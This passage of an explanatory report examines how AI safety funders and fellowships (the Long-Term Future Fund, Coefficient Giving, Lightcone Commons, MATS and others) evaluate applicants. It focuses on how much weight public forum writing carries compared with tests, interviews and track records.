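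That record was evidence about Turner that didn't depend on whether his theory was right, but Habryka wrote that he probably wouldn't have recommended the first grant, $30,000 in 2019, without support from other researchers whose judgment he trusted. By the second grant, in 2020, he had become more open to Turner's approach, and he praised a sequence of posts in which Turner had explained it clearly. Turner received a third grant in 2021.

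Manheim's grant depended on public writing more explicitly than any other. Habryka said he wasn't excited about the project but trusted Manheim's judgment. He cited a paper, a PhD, jobs and good reports from people Manheim had mentored. Another major reason was that Manheim shared his thinking openly online. Habryka wrote that he probably would not have recommended the grant otherwise, and that he would hesitate to recommend another if Manheim stopped. He valued the writing because it let other people engage with the ideas, as well as because it helped him assess Manheim.

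Someone with a strong enough record could get money even for a project the evaluator didn't find promising. Hubinger liked Wentworth's 2021 proposal, which followed on from his favourite of Wentworth's posts. But he said he would have backed Wentworth even if he hadn't liked the proposal, because people who had shown they could do good research deserved "a sort of tenure". Two MIRI researchers also thought highly of Wentworth's work, and four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score.

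Joe Collman received his third grant after an interview made up for a lack of writing. He was working on debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge. Gleave, who evaluated the application, credited him with finding a new problem with the method and thought his latest idea was promising, but could not assess it fully because there was no detailed write-up. The interview persuaded Gleave to recommend $35,000. He added that he would usually expect a clear record of successful projects after several years of funding, and that he would give concrete output more weight if Collman applied again.

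### Before and after 2021

Two years earlier, personal acquaintance had mattered more. In its April report, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended 23 grants, and a few of the explanations mention forum writing. Habryka praised Turner's activity on LessWrong and some "thoughtful essays" there by Jacob L., who was building a forecasting platform. But Alex Zhu, then a fund manager, recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo mainly because he found their research directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. Zhu and Srinivasan had founded a company together.

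Habryka recommended a $20,000 grant for Connor Flexman and disclosed that they lived in the same house. He admitted that he had seen no "concrete, externally verifiable evidence" of Flexman's judgment and competence. He relied on his own impression and a strong recommendation from John Salvatier, a researcher who wanted to work with Flexman.

Tegan McCaslin's grants show the fund relying more on written evidence over time. When Habryka recommended her first $30,000 in 2019, he had read only a little of her research and said it was not why he recommended the grant. He promised to read much more if she applied again for solo research. In 2021, Daniel Eth recommended $80,401 mainly because of what she had produced with the earlier funding, including a report comparing the brains of birds and primates, and not because she had posted it publicly. He thought her work deserved more attention than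 it had received, and advised her to post more of it before it was finished, for example on the EA Forum, to get feedback and find readers.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session, Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds, said he thought some of the April 2019 grants had not been good, though he would not say which. One fund manager disagreed with the more cautious approach that followed and thought pressure to make safer grants had greatly reduced the fund's expected value. Public writing eases this tension a little because a donor can read Flint's posts and decide whether Habryka was right about them, but cannot check what Zhu learned in conversation.

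By 2023, competition for grants was much stiffer. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that between May 2023 and March 2024 the fund accepted 23.7% of the applications that passed an initial screening, compared with 54% in late 2021. The fund paid out 141 grants, but the report explains only seven in detail, too few for a count like the one for 2021 to mean much. Another 13 grantees asked the fund not to report their grants, and 25 asked it to withhold their names.

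Forum writing features prominently in one of the seven explanations. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn research they had already written up on LessWrong, about steering a language model by altering its internal activity, into academic papers. The fund managers considered the research high in quality, so the posts had worked as evidence. But the managers also wanted academics to read and criticize the research and thought the posts might not reach them, so they paid for outside writers to help recast it for an academic audience.

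In another of the seven cases, the fund managers seem to have used a new standard, comparing the applicant with people who had completed the MATS fellowship. Gabriel Mukobi had asked for help with the cost of a master's degree at Stanford, and they judged him better than the median MATS graduate at finding his own research directions and staying motivated. They cited his grades, his research internships and the student group he had started, but no forum posts.

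MATS participants had become an important group of applicants. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, hosted by Zhang (2023), a reader quoted the fund as saying that many of them had applied to continue their research, with applications of "higher-than-usual quality". They had several months of supervised work and a mentor who could describe it, so an outsider with only a few posts was now competing against people with more than one kind of evidence.

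The fund's managers also had little time to read. Habryka estimated in that session that they made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff. At 2,000 working hours a year per full-time employee, that comes to 12 hours for each grant made, and those hours had to cover rejected applications and the fund's other work too. In 2021, another manager had estimated that a typical $20,000 project might take ten hours to evaluate. Managers probably read no more than one or two long posts carefully for most applicants, unless they had come across the applicant's writing before.

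When it announced the first grant round of 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund still listed "independent researchers and writers" among those it often funded. This shows that the fund paid people to write, but not that it used their earlier posts to choose between them.

### What applicants sent in

The fund asked for a short application. According to *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, a guide by a guest manager at a sister fund, the form should take less than two hours once the applicant has a plan, and the answers can be unpolished. In the discussion of the December 2021 report by Bergal and colleagues, the head of EA Funds estimated less than an hour. A reader replied that someone they knew had probably spent more than 30 hours on it, rewriting it at least once and asking several people for advice. The effort may well have been worth it, because the grant changed that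 person's life.

It is unclear whether the application form asked for links to public writing. An early version, *EA Long Term Future Fund Application*, now shows only a notice that it is outdated. But an application written in an hour or two can't contain much evidence about the applicant, so the evaluator had to look elsewhere. Wentworth considered even his day-long applications little work compared with the posts he had already written.

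Some people succeeded without such a body of work. Jay, a software engineer, applied for money to retrain for AI alignment. He had three and a half years of industry experience, a computer science degree from a university he described as ranked around 1,000th, and no machine learning experience beyond half an online course. His application relied on a learning plan, which he refined with advice from a support organization and people at the labs where he hoped to work. His account of the process mentions no earlier posts.

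Jay found it hardest to decide how much to ask for. He gave the fund three figures, 50%, 75% and 100% of his salary as a contractor, and it paid 75%. Five months into the grant, he won a place in a research stream at MATS. He published the full text of his request as an example for others, but he couldn't tell them how strong an applicant needed to be, because the fund had accepted him without saying whether he was a marginal choice.

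Jay's case doesn't contradict Habryka's model, which was about grants for alignment research. Jay wanted to learn, so the fund had less reason to ask whether he could already do research. A plan, a work history and some sign of commitment could be enough to get a grant for a few months of training. Someone who wanted to be paid to pursue their own research ideas needed to provide more evidence.

A researcher who commented on Wentworth's guide took up alignment as a hobby in early 2019, hoping at first only to write helpful comments on other people's posts. He later admitted that the first ideas of his own that he published did not hold up. He moved on to other ideas and spent about a year of evenings and weekends posting about them before he asked the LTFF to fund him full-time, but the fund rejected him.

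The rejection included specific advice on what he would need to reapply. With a job and little spare time, he found the advice hard to follow, but he slowly began working through it. Meanwhile, someone passed his application on to other funders, and a few months later one of them offered him a grant. His year of posts had not been enough for the LTFF, and he doesn't say in his account whether the other funder read them.

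## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and the funds that followed the LTFF

The LTFF was always small beside Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, expected the organization to direct about $1 billion to AI work during 2026. The LTFF gave away less than $35 million in nine years. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

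People can apply to Coefficient Giving for career funding, a project grant or a job as a grantmaker. The published requirements differ a good deal, but none includes forum writing.

### Career funding for individuals

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and similar steps towards work on catastrophic risks. Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a budget of up to half a page, a two-page CV and their academic transcripts. They also answer a few other questions on the form. Staff may ask for more information or a short video interview. The required materials don't include a writing sample, referees or links to past work.

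The criteria leave more room for public writing than the list does. Coefficient Giving particularly wants people who have "deeply engaged" with questions about catastrophic risk, and it looks for evidence that they have thought critically about their plans. An applicant with only 500 words to show this could reasonably point to a post, though a course or a job could show it too. The programme gives nine examples of people it might fund, including a final-year undergraduate, a management consultant and a professor on sabbatical, but describes none of them by what they have written in public.

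Its profiles of four past recipients don't mention posts either. Alexandra Souly was a software engineer at Microsoft who had taken a course from BlueDot Impact, a training nonprofit, and used the grant for a master's degree in machine learning. Cecil Abungu came from constitutional law. The profiles are success stories and don't explain why the applicants were funded, so the omission proves little. But these cases resemble that of Jay, whose work history and study plan were enough for the LTFF to pay for his retraining.

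### Grants for research and organizations

Coefficient Giving made its last open call for technical research when it was still called Open Philanthropy. Applicants to that call, *Request for Proposals* (2025), started with a 300-word expression of interest. Staff then invited promising applicants to describe their research plans, team, timeline and budget. For a small grant, this and a short video call would usually be enough. Grants ranged from about $50,000 to $5 million, and people who had barely thought about the listed topics were welcome to apply.

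For someone whose main evidence was forum writing, the list of topics probably mattered more than the form. Open Philanthropy named 21 research areas and warned that it would hold three to a high bar, including conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Both are common topics on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A good conceptual post was therefore strong evidence of ability in the kind of research Open Philanthropy least wanted from this call, although it said the list reflected what its evaluators knew well, not how important each area was.

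The call for AI governance work, which closed in January 2026, was more explicit about how staff judged applicants. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the first stage mainly assessed whether the project had a plausible way of reducing catastrophic risk, the applicant's track record, and their strategic judgment. Judgment included "reasoning transparency", which roughly means making clear how you reached a conclusion and how sure you are of it. Applicants can show this habit very well in a public post.

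Other preferences in the same call worked against independent writers. Coefficient Giving wanted research projects to have a leader with a record of high-quality research, preferably at an established institution, though named advisers could help make up for a thin record. It also preferred that projects needing less than $200,000 a year go to other funders, and a year's salary for someone developing ideas from their posts would usually have been less than that.

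Muehlhauser explained that his team had closed the governance call to free up staff for a different approach. Increasingly, they identify a gap, look for a founder and help that person start an organization. Much of their success so far came from founders outside their own networks. Since people can't apply to be chosen this way, the change could make visible online work more valuable, but Muehlhauser doesn't say how his staff found these founders. They may have relied on recommendations or on track records of running projects or organizations.

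Coefficient Giving's grant descriptions also contain too little detail to test whether writing influenced a decision. Open Philanthropy described $4.5 million in support for Lightcone Infrastructure in three sentences, which cover the amount, the recipient's activities and the relevant programme. The LTFF's 2021 reports, by contrast, gave reasons for 32 of the 35 individual research grants counted earlier.

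### Jobs as a grantmaker

Coefficient Giving is much more explicit about hiring. Its usual process starts with an application and a first screen, followed by one or two paid work tests, interviews and reference checks. For most of the tests, the graders don't know who took them, so a candidate's forum record can't raise her score on those tests. It could still help her in the first screen or the interviews.

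The recruiting lead, Phil Zealley, defended the tests in Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026). In his experience, a good result often reveals more than an impressive CV or a strong interview. A test might take a candidate five hours, and grading a full round might take staff a week. Zealley said that language models had made writing skills harder to assess, so his team was designing tests around judgment in complex situations and experimenting with video. Hinthorn, in *Coefficient Giving is hiring Research Fellows and Strategy Fellows*, asked applicants to a global health team not to use language models because the models hide a person's own reasoning. These are the closest that staff have come to a public view on judging writing, and both concern applications and tests rather than forum posts.

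In November 2025, Coefficient Giving advertised for technical AI safety grantmakers. The application consisted of a CV and answers to questions on a form, followed by a paid work test of six to eight hours and then interviews. Published safety research was useful but not required, and mattered more for senior posts. The advertisement doesn't define "published", so an Alignment Forum post might count. The most junior role called for roughly six months to two years of relevant experience, which could be anything in which the candidate spent a significant part of their time "thinking, talking, or reading about technical AI safety". Spending a lot of time on the forums might qualify, though the examples given are a research master's degree, a mentorship programme and a job.

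The same team offers a stream at MATS for junior grantmakers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists co-authored papers, relevant education, earlier mentorship programmes and professional experience as examples of a suitable background, but again doesn't mention posts.

In the comments on Muehlhauser's article, one reader had understood that grantmakers needed about six years of experience. Muehlhauser disagreed and named four people his team had hired straight from university or around the time of graduate school. Another commenter complained that organizations encourage applications from people they would never seriously consider, and suspected that the real requirement was 1,000 hours of AI safety work, "preferably working with our friends". Muehlhauser's examples show that being young didn't disqualify applicants, but not how those four people first came to his team's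 attention.

Personal contacts help Coefficient Giving find candidates. It pays $5,000 to anyone who refers a person it hires, and its recruiters ask a network of well-connected people for names. Forum writing could lead to such a recommendation even if no recruiter reads it.

### How the LTFF closed

The LTFF's managers announced on 11 August 2026 that they were stepping back and closing the fund. According to EA Funds, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was a little over $40,000.

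Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained the decision to close it in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. When the LTFF started, few others made grants in AI safety, but several funders now have large programmes for research and career changes. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Some of the grants Parikh liked best, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, carried legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. He found himself limiting the grants he would consider to suit the Centre's operations.

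Parikh didn't want a new team to inherit the LTFF's name, because he saw the fund's record as "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". That was true of its use of forum writing, which Habryka cited far more often than his colleagues did. The LTFF had no published rule about posts, so a successor had none to adopt.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. EA Funds set aside three quarters, about $2.8 million, for existing applications and other long-term projects, much of it to be distributed through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. The remaining $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund. Where it had permission, EA Funds copied almost all outstanding applications to Lightcone Commons so those applicants didn't have to apply again. EA Funds could also pass promising applications to the new fund.

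### The Transformative AI Fund

The Transformative AI Fund has replaced the LTFF as a place where an unknown person can apply at any time without an introduction. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, open to individuals and organizations. It does not list criteria for judging an applicant's writing.

Its priorities have shifted, though. At the launch, EA Funds argued that the field has plenty of ways to find and develop people, including fellowships, courses and retraining grants, but now lacks organizations able to hire them. The fund still supports individuals, but much of its case to donors is about founders. Posts can show that someone understands a problem, but they are weaker evidence that they can recruit staff and keep a project running.

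The LTFF relied mostly on people who worked in the field and made grants in their spare time, and some of them had read applicants' posts for years before receiving their applications. The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at another foundation and worked on AI in venture capital. Full-time staff may have more time for each application, but they won't necessarily know the forums as well.

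EA Funds promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, with a selection of write-ups explaining what the fund supported and why. If those write-ups are as specific as the LTFF's were in 2021, readers will be able to repeat the earlier count of how often they mentioned posts. Readers will still lack information about rejected applicants unless the fund publishes some.

### How Lightcone Commons works

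Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs both forums, launched Lightcone Commons in the summer of 2026 as a platform where donors can share applications, expert advice and costs. Its method comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Habryka, Lightcone's chief executive, expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn had tentatively offered $10 million if others matched it, Moskovitz about $5 million and the LTFF about $2 million.

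A Lightcone Commons application has four sections: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistics. Applicants can structure the first three however they like and keep editing after they submit. By default, every funder and evaluator on the platform can read the application, according to *Apply for funding*.

Lightcone's staff screen each application as it arrives. They tag it by subject, rate it from one to five stars, and attach a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Evaluators then decide the order in which to fund projects. An evaluator might want to fund one project until more money there would do no more good than at a second, then fund both until a third looks equally good, and so on until the money runs out.

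Funders write the same kind of order, but can include evaluators as well as projects. A funder might let a trusted evaluator direct her first $500,000, split control of the next $300,000 between that evaluator and another, and give $50,000 directly to a group she knows. She can read most of the evaluations and watch recorded debates before committing any money.

When several funders want to pay for the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose a funder with $3 million would give a project up to $100,000, and a funder with $1 million would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, so the first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. The second then covers the remaining $50,000 alone, so each pays $75,000 in total. Once all funders have approved their final allocations, they have two months to send the money. If a funder fails to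 pay, Lightcone bars them from future rounds.

Nobody on Lightcone Commons can veto a grant, and one enthusiastic evaluator is enough if funders have given that evaluator money to direct. Under the LTFF's voting system, an application that one manager loved could still fail because the others were lukewarm. The platform should therefore help people whose posts have a few devoted readers.

### What evaluators may count as evidence

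Lightcone Commons evaluators don't have to follow a rubric or read every application. Their instructions neither direct them to look at public writing nor discourage it. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied, and some funders give selected "direct grantors" a budget to spend immediately. In either case, an author could receive money because an evaluator or grantor had read their posts.

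Habryka observed that evaluating applicants is adversarial because they have a reason to pitch themselves aggressively. Old posts are less affected by this incentive, since the author may have written them long before asking anyone for money.

Public writing plays a more obvious part in choosing the evaluators, who recommend grants rather than apply for them. Habryka introduced two of the first seven, Zvi Mowshowitz and Elizabeth Van Nostrand, by mentioning their widely read blogs. His list of people he hoped to recruit, none of whom had yet agreed, includes someone he credited with 1,188 book reviews. He advised funders who don't already trust an evaluator to spend about ten hours on evaluations, debates and the evaluators' other writing. Evaluators may use a pseudonym, but he expected pseudonymous evaluators to attract less money because funders would find it harder to learn about them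 elsewhere.

Evaluators' time limits how closely they can read applicants' own work. Habryka told them to expect to spend at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 hours each quarter after that. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, described a recent SFF round with more than 200 applications left after filtering. The expected 30 hours would have allowed nine minutes for each. He spent more than 30 hours and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt short of time.

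Mowshowitz planned to handle this on Lightcone Commons by excluding anything outside his core interests by default. An applicant with excellent posts on a subject he doesn't follow would gain nothing from him. He also worried that directing money might damage his "epistemic environment", though this had not happened during his work for SFF. It could happen if people started writing to please the evaluators who read them, which would make their posts less informative.

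According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the first round's grants were final by mid-November 2026, and Lightcone had published a report on them.

### The forum operator as funder

Lightcone can now affect a forum writer's prospects at several points. Its moderators decide whether a newcomer's first post appears on LessWrong, and its administrators can promote posts to the Alignment Forum. If the writer later applies for money through Lightcone Commons, its staff rate the application and Habryka, a former LTFF manager, may rank it. He also chooses the evaluators, except those whom funders bring.

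A few people and organizations also fund both the forum where researchers publish and the grants they apply for. Besides the $4.5 million already mentioned, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million over two years for Lightcone. Of that, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. Moskovitz, the main donor behind those grants, then offered money for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Funding a forum doesn't show that a funder uses its posts to choose among applicants.

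When the LTFF sent its remaining money through the platform, Lightcone waived the 3% platform fee and the 2% evaluator fee to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Those fees would have come to $100,000 on $2 million. A commenter on EA Funds' announcement welcomed the waiver but thought it did not address the larger issue of bias in where the money goes. The field is so small that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, which the commenter considered inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it.

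A reader of the Lightcone Commons announcement asked whether staff would base the star ratings only on an application's clarity and completeness, or would judge its likely impact before any evaluator saw it. The instructions to evaluators don't explain what the stars measure. Evaluators can ignore the stars, but someone with hundreds of applications to read will probably start with those that have five.

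The platform's design partly addresses the concern. Funders keep control of their money and can bring their own evaluators or ignore Habryka's rankings. By default, every funder and evaluator can see everyone else's funding order, so favouritism would be easier to notice than it was inside the LTFF. Habryka's long experience of the forums may also make him a better judge of the people who write there.

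But his knowledge and his staff's ratings aren't independent evidence. If Lightcone's team promotes a post, rates its author's application highly and ranks the project near the top, a funder may mistake one group's opinion of the same work for three separate endorsements. A writer who has clashed with LessWrong's moderators might also reasonably wonder whether that will hurt their application. There is no evidence that moderation decisions influence the ratings, and Lightcone could reassure these applicants by publishing a rule that keeps the two separate.

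## What MATS and other fellowships ask applicants to show

Many newcomers now face their first selection process when they apply for a fellowship, and a place on one can lead to a grant or a job. MATS is a full-time research fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London. Its Winter 2027 cohort will run for 12 weeks from January, and MATS will pay each fellow $6,400 a month and provide housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. It had 631 alumni when it opened applications for that cohort.

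MATS divides its research into seven tracks, such as theory, policy and empirical work, and each track into streams. A stream is a research group with one or more mentors. For the summer of 2026, MATS planned to have 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Mentors rank their own applicants, so the same forum post may matter a lot to one mentor and not at all to another.

### Advice to applicants

In its guide to getting in, MATS says mentors look for evidence that applicants can learn quickly, do strong research and produce results. It names publications, blog posts and open-source projects as ways to show this. It also advises people to publish posts and share their findings to build a track record and gain strong references. Wentworth gave would-be independent researchers much the same advice.

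The guide recommends LessWrong and the Alignment Forum only as places to share ideas and get feedback. It doesn't suggest that a post there counts for more than one on a personal site. Posts are a small part of a long list of suggestions, which includes part-time research programmes, a master's or PhD, self-directed projects and technical boot camps.

MATS (2026) described its ideal applicant for the Summer 2026 cohort as having strong motivation, about as much knowledge of AI safety as an introductory course provides, and either earlier technical research, generally at postgraduate level, or a background suited to policy work. It mentioned writing ability only for policy professionals and didn't mention forum posts. By these criteria, a post reporting a small experiment could count as earlier research, while an opinion piece would mostly show that its author had read about the subject.

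### The Winter 2027 application

The table follows the stages MATS set out for the Winter 2027 cohort. The last column is inferred from what each stage involves.

| Stage | What applicants do | Who decides | Where a forum post could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General application, closed 6 September | Describe their background, write short answers, name two referees, take a 20-minute reasoning test | MATS | In the background section or an answer |
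| Standardized assessments, September (empirical track only) | Take one or two tests of research taste and technical skill | MATS | Nowhere |
| Stream selection, September | Answer each stream's questions, sometimes with a research proposal | Mentors, at the next stage | As support for an answer |
| Mentor review, October to early November | Attend interviews and do work tests, if the mentor wants them | Mentors | In an interview, or because the mentor already knows it |

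The general application includes two longer answers of about 200 to 600 words each, so applicants have some room to discuss a post. The reasoning test covers numbers, probability and spatial reasoning, and the coding assessment takes three to five hours. A post can't raise an applicant's score on either test. After mentors rank applicants and applicants rank streams, MATS combines both rankings to decide on offers.

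A post could also help an applicant find a referee, such as a researcher who discussed it with them in the comments. MATS contacts referees for only some of the applicants who reach the second stage, and asks them to fill in a form rather than write a letter. A researcher who has only exchanged comments with an applicant may have less to put on that form than a supervisor who has watched them work.

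Applicants can be less sure who would read a post linked in the general application. For the Summer 2026 cohort, a language model screened the general applications and rated how well each applicant suited each stream. Mentors later saw the ratings but made their own decisions, according to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* It is unclear whether MATS used a model in the same way for Winter 2027, or whether a model would open links. An applicant is therefore safer stating the post's main finding in the answer itself.

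That cohort was also the first whose applications MATS reviewed centrally. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, people applied directly to streams for the Winter 2026 cohort. Mentors judged each applicant mainly on the application to their own stream, but could also read that person's applications to other streams. For Summer 2025, MATS had told applicants that their answers to mentors' questions and their relevant research experience would count most.

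A mentor who had followed someone's posts for a year could once have picked that person out of the applications. Now the applicant may fail a central test before the mentor sees their name. The change matters most for empirical applicants, because applicants on the other tracks go straight from the general application to choosing streams.

### What individual streams look for

MATS's *Autumn 2026* says some applicants may also have to provide a writing sample, depending on the tracks, streams and mentors they choose. MATS sometimes sets a writing test. About 82 policy and governance applicants took one for the Summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*.

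Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, is the most explicit about welcoming posts. In MATS's *Richard Ngo*, he sets no required qualifications and is "excited about candidates who have written great blog posts" or done creative projects. He adds that the best candidates probably have something interesting to say about his work, so a thoughtful reply to one of his essays might help an applicant more than a post on an unrelated subject. Another version of MATS's *Richard Ngo* gives clarity of reasoning as his main criterion and doesn't mention posts.

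Other theory mentors want more formal evidence. Across the track, MATS cares less about an applicant's background than about proven ability to do hard formal work, "ideally with written output we can read". A post containing an original proof would fit that description. But one stream in the track, on a mathematical approach to understanding how neural networks learn, looks for publications by default.

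Abram Demski, who studies when people can justifiably trust AI systems, requires applicants to be able to read and write proofs. He estimates an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*. He doesn't ask for forum posts, although a good one could show both skills.

Mentors who work on strategy also want clear writing, but don't necessarily want to see past examples. Forethought, a small research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, looks for people who "write and think clearly" and have good judgment about which questions matter. MATS's *Forethought* contains no request for posts. In MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting*, the mentors of one stream ask applicants to sharpen one of three project proposals or suggest their own. Applicants who have already posted about the subject will have a head start,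 but they still have to write something new.

A post is probably least useful to a mentor who needs someone to run experiments. Arthur Conmy, who tests interpretability methods on safety problems, told applicants that getting projects done fast was highly important. He enjoys steering projects himself and finds that easier than teaching someone to work quickly. A post may describe an excellent experiment without showing how long it took.

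### Neel Nanda's research task

Neel Nanda leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He has supervised dozens of MATS fellows and selects them through his own process. In 2024, he already relied mostly on a work task and did not interview applicants.

For the intake that closed on 29 August 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They then sent him a write-up of what they had learned, and could spend up to two more hours on an executive summary. His ideal application taught him something new. The applicant would form a hypothesis, look for evidence for and against it, and explain the result clearly. He warned applicants not to rush the writing, because he valued communication. They could use AI tools, which the general MATS application did not allow.

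Applicants could submit interpretability work they had already done, but Nanda held it to a higher standard. This makes sense because six months of work with an experienced supervisor should look better than 12 hours of work by someone equally able. He could only guess how much to discount existing work for the extra time and supervision.

The task also gives people without a record a chance to show what they can do. Five of the eight fellows he supervised in summer 2025 had minimal interpretability experience when they started. His four most recent cohorts included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders, as well as nine current or recent PhD students in machine learning. If he had relied on portfolios, he would probably have chosen more people who had already had the time and mentoring to build them.

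Nanda's task lets applicants choose the problem, so he can see whether they pick a good one, which an ordinary work test doesn't show. That freedom makes the results harder to compare, and Nanda described his assessments as "super noisy". Applicants could also study for as long as they liked beforehand. The biggest drawback is that most applicants spend 12 hours or more and don't get in. Nanda tried to make that time worthwhile by designing a task that resembles real research, and rejected applicants can still develop their write-ups into posts.

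No one earned a full place with the write-up either. About 32 applicants went on to a paid five-week online phase, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight then joined the 12-week programme, largely on the strength of the sprint. Nanda had watched them do research for two weeks before committing to supervise them, and so learned far more about them than any selector could from a post.

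People who missed the last cut could still benefit. Five of them found other MATS mentors after taking part in the Summer 2025 round, and Conmy later planned to interview participants Nanda couldn't take. The numbers stayed the same for the next intake, with about 32 places in the online phase and eight in the programme, according to Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*

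### Two applicants' accounts

One applicant to the Summer 2024 cohort interviewed with 12 mentors and received offers from five, which was unusual. Mentors were most interested in two projects on the applicant's CV: a benchmark that tests whether a model has "unlearned" dangerous knowledge, and work on tests of AI autonomy at METR, a research nonprofit. They asked much less about software engineering or a survey paper on AI deception.

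The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's interests mattered much more than other experience. MATS had rejected the applicant in earlier rounds, which the applicant now blamed more on a lack of exciting safety research than on applying to too few mentors. The survey paper is probably the work in this account most like a typical forum post, and it attracted little interest.

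Written answers also mattered less than the applicant had expected. The applicant answered questions from 13 mentors and got three interviews as a result, while another mentor made an offer without receiving any answers. The interviews mostly involved coming up with research ideas and making them more concrete under questioning. In hindsight, the applicant would have spent less time reading mentors' old papers and more time practising developing ideas this way.

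An applicant to the Autumn 2026 cohort had almost the opposite experience. They had just finished a degree in mathematics and computer science, and their CV listed three papers in other fields but no machine-learning experience. They answered 14 questions for nine streams, writing about 4,500 words over 20 to 25 hours. Eight streams rejected them. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, interviewed them for 25 minutes and made an offer.

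The applicant got the impression that their essay was the main reason for the interview. In it, they described an experiment in detail, including which models they would use and how early results would change the plan. They advised others to avoid popular topics and follow-ups that a paper already suggests. Their coding score of 435 out of 600 seemed low compared with scores others had reported online, but it didn't keep them out.

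The applicants' different backgrounds could explain why their accounts differ. The first had relevant research to discuss, so mentors didn't need much from the written answers, while the second had none and had to use the answers to show how they would approach a safety problem. Changes to the process between 2024 and 2026 may also explain some of the difference. Both applicants were guessing at mentors' reasons. Because both succeeded, their accounts can't show whether rejected applicants wrote equally good answers.

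Neither applicant mentions public posts as a reason for an offer. But someone who has spent a year posting research ideas and answering criticism has practised much of what the second applicant had to do in about a week. That practice could help even if no mentor reads the posts.

### Competition and gaming

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022, its first round with open applications. In the summer of 2025, it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application. For Summer 2026, MATS counted about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places, enough for 5% to 6% of them.

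A MATS representative cited the 2022 and 2025 figures in a public exchange about whether the quality of its fellows had declined. The representative said mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. A critic who hires for Lightcone replied that the falling acceptance rate was the reason to worry. The critic appealed to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. With more competition for each place, applicants have more reason to work on whatever MATS measures.

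The critic also suspected that mentors' ratings had risen because MATS had added mentors who mainly wanted machine-learning skills. The representative largely agreed that more mentors now cared most about carrying out research, but thought this was good. So their disagreement was partly about what fellows should be good at, which better coding scores couldn't resolve.

Heavier competition gives applicants more reason to fake a signal, but doesn't necessarily make it easier to fake. In the earlier invented pool of 1,000 applicants, 40 strong ones and 45 weak ones had a good post. A selector who accepts 33% of applicants could take all 85, but one who accepts 4.3% has only 43 places and needs another way to choose among them. If competition also doubled the number of weak applicants with a good post to 90, the strong applicants' share of good posts would fall from 47% to 31%.

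This gives MATS a reason to use tests that are hard to prepare for. The Autumn 2026 applicant thought people could do little to prepare for either the coding test or the research-taste test, though one person's impression is weak evidence. Even a test that nobody games can fail to measure what a mentor wants, as the critic feared.

In the same exchange, a MATS mentor said that some mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking, but fellows' careers benefit most from projects that outsiders can easily recognize as achievements. This mentor had spent a 2017 internship mostly thinking about AI safety and produced some blog posts but "nothing particularly legible". For a recent cohort, the mentor had looked for people who would be happy to do the same.

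Someone without a PhD or coding skills replied that they had struggled to find mentors who wanted fellows with their background. For such an applicant, a few good posts may be the best evidence available, but most streams probably won't give them much weight.

### Other programmes

SPAR, a remote research programme that takes part-time participants and pays no stipend, is easier to get into than MATS. It accepted about 300 people in one recent round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Even so, its most popular project received 249 applications in the autumn of 2025. SPAR's *Advice for applying* warns that mentors often want very specific expertise, such as economics, technical writing or a particular programming language, and that brilliant applicants may miss out if their skills don't match. A forum post would help most if it showed the skill the project needs.

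The MATS Residency gives past work a much larger role. It supports longer independent projects, and one of its tracks lasts two years. For the intake that closed on 31 October 2026, MATS asked every applicant for one work sample, two referees, a plan and short written answers. The sample could be a paper, a code repository, a technical report, a policy analysis or "another substantial research output". A long forum post reporting original research could reasonably qualify, although MATS doesn't list posts among its examples.

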